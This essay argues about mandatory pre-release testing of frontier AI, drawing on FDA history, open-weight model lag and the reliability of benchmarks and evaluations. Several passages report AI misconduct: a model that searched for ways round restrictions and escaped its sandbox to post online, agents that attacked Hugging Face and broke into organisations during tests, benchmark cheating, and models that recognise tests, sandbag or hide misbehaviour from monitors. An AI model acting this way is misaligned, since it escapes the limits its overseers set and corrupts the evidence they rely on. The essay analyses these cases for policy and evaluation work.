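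They would therefore put the main defences "downstream", at the points where an attack has to succeed. Against phishing, that means spam filters, browsers that block fake sites and staff training. Against biological weapons, it means controls on dangerous materials and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI. "AI safety is not a model property", an essay of March 2024, makes the same point in its title. Narayanan and Kapoor list it among their most important essays in *At a glance*.

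Opponents' best precedent is software that finds security flaws. Fuzzers, programs that feed strange inputs to other software until it crashes, have for years found flaws on a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders had an advantage because they have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, that such transitions can hurt. When computer viruses first spread through the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

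The same essay calls a government intervention extraordinary if it restricts something before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't the ones doing the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. Under this definition, the more of these conditions an intervention meets, the better its justification must be. The essay cites encryption as one warning from history. The US government restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but eventually gave way, and online commerce now depends on encryption. The essay doesn't object to every evaluation before release, because a voluntary one, done well, could give defenders more time.

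A test required by Congress would be extraordinary in the first two ways but not the third. The government has intervened without such a law over Anthropic's Mythos, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" (quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*). In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) criticise the habit of stretching laws that Congress wrote for other industries, and want a new expert agency instead.

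A more serious problem is that some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. A tester can see the danger in instructions for making a virus spread more easily without further context, whereas phishing consists of innocent steps. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act at each of those points. This is true, but it relies on governments acting, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the record so far "underwhelming". Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, takes the danger of mass casualties seriously but still rejects a strict regime to keep such models from spreading, which she thinks would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". She also prefers resilience, so her argument relies on governments taking the same actions.

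Narayanan and Kapoor call the danger that AI itself pursues the wrong goals and causes a catastrophe "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further observations settled the question. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, disputes six claims from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including the idea that society can give speculative risks a low priority. The asteroid seems to me a better example for supporters of tests, because astronomers resolved the doubt with observations made years before the possible impact.

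Narayanan and Kapoor also expected that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work before anyone let it make consequential decisions. Careful organisations do adopt technology this way, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test and had not been given any work.

### What release teaches

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text, but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions over the following months, and the full one in November. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the company's initial caution to a view it no longer held. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap, which would mean developers could practise only by treating existing weak systems as though they were far more dangerous than they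 are. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and thought developers learn to make the next one safe by watching people use the current one.

Under what OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*, developers see how people actually misuse a model, and the public gets time to adjust to each improvement before the next. On this view, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But if a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI said it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release only the tools and discoveries the model produced.

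Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement favoured release unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He had worked on GPT-2's release and considered its stages to be iterative deployment already. OpenAI had joined gradual release to a presumption in favour of release, and his objection separates them. A developer can release models gradually and still have to show, at every stage, that the next one is acceptable.

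There is good evidence that use reveals things that tests miss. In 2023, early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot found that it became hostile or declared its love in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected conversations of more than a few turns, so they probably would not have included long ones in a required test. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Tests can also be a poor guide to useful abilities. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is very weak evidence of whether it can practise law. To find out, someone has to build a product and watch lawyers work with it.

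OpenAI's more recent position gives tests a larger role. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works alone for long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it, which the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI noticed the problem during limited internal use and paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something a user would never approve. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the misses minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set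 of tests can anticipate everything, but that tests before deployment "remain essential".

This is a good argument for widening access slowly, but a much weaker one for releasing a model to the public without a test, because OpenAI's own staff found these failures before any release. A law could require the same sequence of tests, then limited use, then more tests.

Limited use wasn't entirely contained, either. In one case the model got out of its restricted environment and used a public website to post a new method for training small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it. No one was worse off, but OpenAI would have had just as much trouble taking back something dangerous.

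### Small companies and open weights

A test costs roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose the staff, computing and legal work come to $5 million. That is 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Opponents expect such costs to leave the market to a few large companies. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a safety problem too, because when everyone uses the same model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

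An exemption for small companies, like the one in Anthropic's framework, avoids most of the cost, but it lets a small company release a dangerous model untested.

Open-weight models raise a separate problem, which an exemption for small companies doesn't solve. Under its framework, Anthropic judges a model's risk with its safeguards on, but anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filters and train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests. A closed model could therefore pass because of its filters while an open model with the same abilities fails. For the most capable models, a required test could amount to a ban on open release, even if Congress hadn't voted for a ban.

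Fear of such limits seems to have prompted Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that it had 235 signatories by early August and reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban after what happened to Fable 5. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta signed, and OpenAI joined later, but Anthropic did not. The signatories say open models let a hospital or a factory run AI on its own computers, adapt it and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that defenders need models as strong as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and want protections that respond to demonstrated harms. The letter does not mention a required test,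 so signing it doesn't commit a company to opposing one.

Some signatories have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Many of the world's largest technology companies signed the letter, so it is also hard to read as a plea from small firms.

Meta has long been the most prominent American defender of open weights, though its position has shifted. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open models should be safer because more people can examine them, and that keeping models closed offers little protection when foreign spies can steal the weights. A year later, writing about superintelligence, he said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

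The main reply is that users of open-source software install a fix once its maintainers publish one, but an attacker will keep the old version of an open model even if its developer publishes a safer one. Amodei makes this argument, and the letter's signatories admit that developers can't control weights after releasing them. Their comparison with open-source software is therefore sound for finding flaws but weak for fixing them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, proposes assessing each model's risks to decide how openly its developer may release it, but it found no commonly adopted standard for doing so.

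### What a test would buy if open models are four months behind

Kapoor and Narayanan think release restrictions can keep an ability from the public for only "a few months", because open models soon catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind, and the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. Both estimates are about a year old but good enough for a rough calculation.

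Suppose the lag is four months, or 120 days. On day 0 an American company finishes a closed model that could help criminals break into hospital networks. A national body needs 30 days to test it.

| | The public gets the closed model | Anyone can download an equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No required test | Day 0 | Day 120 |
| The model passes a 30-day test | Day 30 | Day 120 to 150 |
| The model fails and the company can't release it | Never | Day 120 or later |

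The later dates in the last column allow for *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. Outside developers who depend on it can't start until the closed model is available, so delaying that model delays them too. Axios reports that the Trump administration has accused Chinese companies of copying American frontier models. If open developers rely heavily on copying, blocking a closed model could hold them back for much longer than four months, and the estimate of "a few months" would be too low.

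The test therefore gives defenders 30 days if the model passes and about four months if it fails. That could be enough time to secure a hospital's computers, as long as someone warns the hospital. After Mythos, an article in Lawfare suggested that a few weeks' notice might have been all defenders needed.

Four months is much less useful against a biological threat. The same article mentions vaccines, resilient infrastructure and stockpiles of equipment, all of which take far longer. The first authorised covid vaccine came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus they haven't seen. People would mostly use the time for quicker measures, such as stricter checks on DNA orders.

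Much of this benefit comes from early warning, as in Ball and Frazier's scheme, and doesn't require the power to block a release. If the testers warn hospitals on day 30, the hospitals have 90 days before criminals can download an equivalent model with no filters, even if the closed model goes on sale at once. A veto adds protection against people who get past the closed model's filters during those 90 days. Its value therefore depends on how good the filters are, and it is worth blocking a model like the hypothetical Heron, whose filters are fairly easy to evade.

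### The victims of delay

In May 2026 the White House suggested vetting frontier models the way the FDA vets drugs, then backed away from the idea within 48 hours, according to *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026). Economists have argued for half a century about whether the FDA's system does more harm than good.

A regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful drug or of holding up a good one. The victims of the first mistake can be identified and can testify to Congress. Someone who dies a year before a good drug arrives is just as much a victim, but the family will probably never know that the drug existed. Officials who get blamed only for the first mistake have a reason to wait too long.

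The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this in 1973 by studying the law that Congress passed after thalidomide, which made companies prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs reaching Americans fell from about 40 a year in the decade before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman doubted that the missing drugs were mostly useless. If many of the older drugs had been useless, he reasoned, doctors would have found out and demand for them would have dropped within a few years, but he saw little sign of this. He concluded that patients had lost far more from the absence of good drugs than they had saved by not buying bad ones, and he compared the net loss to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases.

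Critics disputed both steps. In 1978 Henry Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, so the American law can't explain the whole decline. Sales were also a poor guide to whether drugs worked. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had allowed before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing them for years.

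The heart drug practolol shows how hard it is to weigh the harm of delaying a drug against the harm of releasing it too early. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that it could save 10,000 American lives a year, and it became a standard example of deadly delay. British doctors, who could already prescribe it, found after several years of wide use that it sometimes damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, which the trials had missed. Some patients had lost their sight by then, and the maker withdrew the drug.

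Later evidence suggests that regulators can shorten the wait without dropping the test. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and had led to the loss of at most 56,000 through unsafe drugs.

The argument about invisible victims applies well to AI. If a better model would have caught a tumour that last year's model missed, nobody will trace the patient's death to a delayed release. But the proposed wait is 30 days, compared with years for a drug, and people can use the previous model in the meantime. Testing each new model for 30 days would keep the public about a month behind, and the delays wouldn't accumulate. Opponents can fairly answer that short waits tend to grow, as they did at the FDA, where the average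 review went from about seven months before the 1962 law to about thirty months by 1967.

This argument is also in tension with the first one. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects AI's effects to take "decades, not months or years" because organisations change slowly. If he is right, delaying the start of that process by a month would do very little harm. Delay would do much more harm if AI will soon cure diseases, but most people who expect that also expect the dangers to arrive quickly.

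The comparison with drugs is weakest on who gets hurt. A drug's side effects fall on the patients who take it, and Peltzman could estimate a drug's value from what buyers were willing to pay. The price a customer will pay for a model doesn't reflect the harm to a stranger who catches a virus that someone else made with its help. Peltzman's method would therefore leave out the harm from AI that supporters of a binding test worry about most.

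### Evidence that would weaken the case

The case against waiting would be much weaker if investigators found a serious harm that a practical test would have caught and that could not be undone after release. For example, they might trace an outbreak to an open-weight model whose developer had never run a standard test of its biology knowledge. No public case from 2026 fits this description. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and the training method that OpenAI's model posted could not be taken back but did no harm. Officials were able to suspend Fable 5 after its release because Anthropic had kept the weights.

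The July letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for scams and most hacking, where society can absorb the first few cases and learn from them, but for engineered pandemics it would mean waiting until the first one had done terrible harm.

The case against a required test would weaken if open models fell a year or more behind closed ones, or turned out to depend mostly on copying them, because a veto on release would then leave enough time for defences that take longer than a software update. The case would grow stronger if models kept passing well-designed tests and then causing the harms they had been tested for, since a required test would then delay release without protecting anyone.

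## Whether tests can establish what a system can do

The senators' bill, Anthropic's framework and Utah's trials all rest on the assumption that testers can find out what a system can do. They usually can when the system succeeds at a test. If a model breaks into a practice network, it can break into that network under the test's conditions, and no later failure will change that. A failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability, therefore matters most when a model appears harmless.

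### Trying more than once

Suppose a model carries out a certain attack in 5% of single attempts. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, and may well report that the model can't do it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With 100 attempts the chance is over 99%. A criminal who can leave the model running all weekend needs only one attempt to work. A tester who sees 20 failures in 20 attempts can't conclude much, because by the 3/*n* rule the success rate could still be as high as about 15%.

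The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A 5% success rate across a set of tasks could also mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never the others, in which case repeated attempts don't help. The criminal also has to recognise a success. A hacker knows when he has got in, but someone with 20 different answers to a biology question has no quick way to tell which is right.

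In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much extra attempts and working time help models. They gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write, for each attempt at a task. This was between ten and a thousand times the usual allowance. The tasks came from five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, and in the other half it was told whether the answer was right.

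Submitting more than one answer raised scores on every benchmark. Separate attempts, like those in the calculation above, helped most with self-contained questions and least when the model had to work in a persistent environment such as a code base. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined user could probably get better results from the same models.

The number of tokens a model is allowed in a single attempt can also greatly affect the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when the allowance rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. The tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, so a one-minute task takes thousands, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A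 fixed allowance therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, however able the model is. No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, until it had at least 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a technical paper on AISI's simulated attacks, reports no point at which more tokens stopped helping.

A score that is still rising when the test stops is a lower bound on what the model can do. Newer models also gain more from a larger token allowance, so a tester who keeps the same allowance for years will underestimate both the models' ability and how fast it is improving. AISI found that, over the past year, the trend in its hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's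 score levelled off within the usual allowance. A model can test its own code by running it, but it has no such check on its medical advice.

A government agency with 30 days and a limited budget would have to stop testing fairly early. AISI is trying to work out the smallest allowance at which each test becomes informative. An agency also couldn't save money by assuming that a new model can do whatever the old one could, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

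A model can fail a test for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment, so the result showed little about whether it could attack the equipment. A newer version of the same model soon completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

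### Two set-ups for one puzzle test

The same model, Astra, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports Astra's results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
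| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's features also preserve its private reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. Astra did better with these features at no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the features also cost less, at about $19,000, than the 62.7% run without them, at about $26,000. In the standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than at none, an oddity that a single published score would not have shown.

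OpenAI had complained about the standard arrangement in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize has since run Astra both ways and found a large difference.

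The best score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize compares companies' models on the standard harness because it gives every model the same interface. The higher score is more useful for judging what Astra can do for a customer, since ChatGPT uses the same two features. It is also more useful for safety testing, because an attacker would use them too.

Confusing a model's ability with the effect of its harness can greatly exaggerate progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread in September, and TNW had published it too. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, a remarkable gain for one summer.

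Comparisons with people need similar care. People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, but the percentage score also depends on how many moves the player takes. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. A headline that AI had nearly caught up with humanity's 100% would therefore compare AI's percentage score with the share of environments people can solve.

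### What counts as a success

Even when the conditions are settled, a tester has to decide which attempts count. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

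| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The longest estimate is about 24 times the shortest, and 11,400 hours is five and a half years of full-time work. METR fits a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Few of the tasks are very long, so scoring a handful of them differently moves the crossing point a long way. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of those very long tasks.

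Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underrate a model that might have been able to do the work properly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The wording of the instructions probably also affects how often a model cheats. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. That is a reasonable expert judgement. But if a law had banned the release of models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's usual rule and failed under either of the others.

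### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming ability. It has 500 problems from real open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of what is wrong, and writes a fix. It passes if the fixed code passes automated tests that the model doesn't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked whether the model had fixed additional bugs that it had not been told about.

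The faulty tests affected 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If no honest repair could pass them, the highest possible score was around 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, and the faulty tests may explain much of the slowdown.

The benchmark also had a fault that pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair, or exact details from the problem, for at least some tasks, evidently because it had seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Since some faults lowered the score and others raised it, nobody could tell from the total how good a model was. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now rates the benchmark as "Flawed".

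OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. AI agents found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, with a researcher making the final decision. Engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks found 249.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher rate means passing 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by one count, and 482 by the engineers' count. At least 56 of the passes were therefore on broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of the automatic tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes.

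OpenAI benefits when people blame bad questions for its models' failures, and the first audit looked only at problems that a model kept failing. An audit that starts from failures will mostly find undeserved failures. The audit of SWE-bench Pro also looked for undeserved passes, but the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Both sets may still contain other faults.

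### Ten attempts at a network

AISI's simulated attacks are expensive, so it runs each model only a few times. The first version of Mythos Preview completed one of them, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 of 10 for the newer version and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten attempts per model are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview is twice as good as the other two.

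A confidence interval shows how little ten attempts can establish about a success rate. If the first version's true rate were 6.7%, it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten. If its true rate were 65%, it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. Rates between those two are reasonably compatible with three successes in ten, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The same method gives 26% to 88% for six successes in ten.

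The intervals overlap heavily. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, their scores would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so one comparison could take up to 8 billion.

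Partial progress gives somewhat more information. In the first evaluation, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview completed the attack three times, which shows that it can do so regardless of the intervals and averages.

The simulated network has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore says only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks that it has already entered. More attempts on the same network would narrow the interval but wouldn't show whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

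### Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Even a test with sound questions and many attempts can measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself. For example, they report a good score on mathematics problems as an ability to reason mathematically.

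In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers that introduced these benchmarks, 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

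One example in the review is a school mathematics exam that developers often use to test models. Students take it without calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. The review covers no papers after 2024, and practice may have improved since.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them. They dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems and compared how the rest ranked the models. If the benchmarks are valid, two tests of reasoning should rank models in much the same order and agree with each other more closely than either does with a test of knowledge. But reasoning and knowledge tests often agreed with each other as closely as two reasoning tests did.

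A benchmark's scoring method also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Benchmarks that used another AI model to grade free-form answers tended to resemble each other, even when they were meant to measure different things. On some safety subjects, including bias, benchmarks with the same purpose often agreed only weakly.

BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, the model reads that a man and a woman go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced, but it may also just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so a company could reduce its reported bias just by building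 a model that reasons better.

These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a machine. Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, and the open models alone ranged from half a billion to 685 billion weights. Similarly, taller schoolchildren know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't correct for general ability. Weak agreement among tests of bias may also only mean that "bias" covers several different things.

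Some benchmarks did give clearly different results. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests ranked them in nearly the opposite order to tests of whether they refuse harmless ones, as the designers intended. Still, a regulator would be safer asking about specific tasks than about general qualities. The finding that a model completed a particular 32-step attack is meaningful even if nobody can define hacking ability, whereas a score of 70 on safety may not be.

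### Models that recognise a test

All these errors could occur even if a system had no idea it was being tested, but current models often have some idea. Part of the evidence for this *evaluation awareness* comes from asking them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. On the measure that Epic used for its sepsis alarm, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline scored 0.92. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

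Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by withholding information it should have reported. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore be absent when the model does not treat the work as a test.

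A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, it misbehaves at most 0.3% of the time. Now suppose it recognised 900 of those tests and behaved as well as it could in them. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, so the limit rises to 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the tests set no limit. Tests of ability have the same problem, since a model could do badly on purpose, which evaluators call *sandbagging*.

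METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and seemed to know a good deal about its own situation. METR still found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it might worry more if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. This makes a pass mark hard to set, because a better result could mean that a model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR thinks that telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before deployment doesn't provide.

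Evaluators respond by making tests more like real work, often building them from records of real use. They also read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and some developers avoid training on that reasoning so that they are less likely to teach the model to hide things in it. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for patterns associated with recognising a test, dampen them, and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. Developers can also monitor models during internal use, where the work is real. None of these methods can show that a model didn't recognise a test, but they make it less likely that a clean result depends entirely on the model recognising one.

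### Proof in place of tests

Some researchers want stronger evidence than any test can give. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose mathematical proof. Their framework has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
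- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in the same mathematical terms.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that helps run an electricity grid, the world model would contain the equations for how power flows, a range for demand and a probability for each kind of breakdown. The specification might allow a line to exceed its rated load at most once in a thousand years. The verifier would have to show that the AI's plans keep to this limit in every situation the world model allows, whereas a tester can try only some of them. If the proof succeeded, it wouldn't matter how many attempts testers could make or whether the AI recognised a test.

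Engineers have produced proofs like this for ordinary software. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. Proofs about neural networks have mostly covered small ones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units. Frontier models are vastly larger. One way around this is to leave the large model unverified and have it produce a plan or program with a proof that a simple, trustworthy checker can examine.

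The main objection to formal verification is that nobody can describe the world well enough. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. Proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would require a mathematical model of what it does inside a human body, which biologists don't have. A specification for a general-purpose chatbot is just as difficult to write, because it would have to let the chatbot help a salesperson with a friendly email but not give a fraudster the same help.

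Experience with verified software supports part of this objection. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. The bugs came from mistaken assumptions that the proofs relied on, for instance about the surrounding software.

Supporters can answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models to design bridges and aircraft, and that a model can include a margin for its own errors. A proof also makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can see which ones to challenge. This answer is convincing for a power grid, where the physics is well understood and an overload is easy to define, but much less so for the persuasion, biology and general office work that people worry about with frontier models.

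Progress since 2024 has been uneven. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to develop the approach. AI has also become much better at writing proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for writing verified programs, and in 27% in Lean, which mathematicians use. These figures are a year old, and the models have improved since. But the researchers supplied the specifications, and getting better at writing proofs doesn't by itself show what needs to be proved. Nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for a frontier model in general use.

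In the near term, proofs may be more useful for the software that confines a model than for the model itself, because the limits on a test environment are much easier to specify than good behaviour in the world. Such proofs would still not have prevented every failure of 2026. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations because staff had misconfigured the tests, and a proof would have helped only if it had covered those settings.

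### Claims that tests can support

A test can now establish that a particular version of a model has done a specific task with stated tools and resources. One success is enough if someone has checked that the model didn't cheat or remember the answer. With enough attempts, testers can also estimate how often the model succeeds on similar tasks and compare it with another model under the same conditions.

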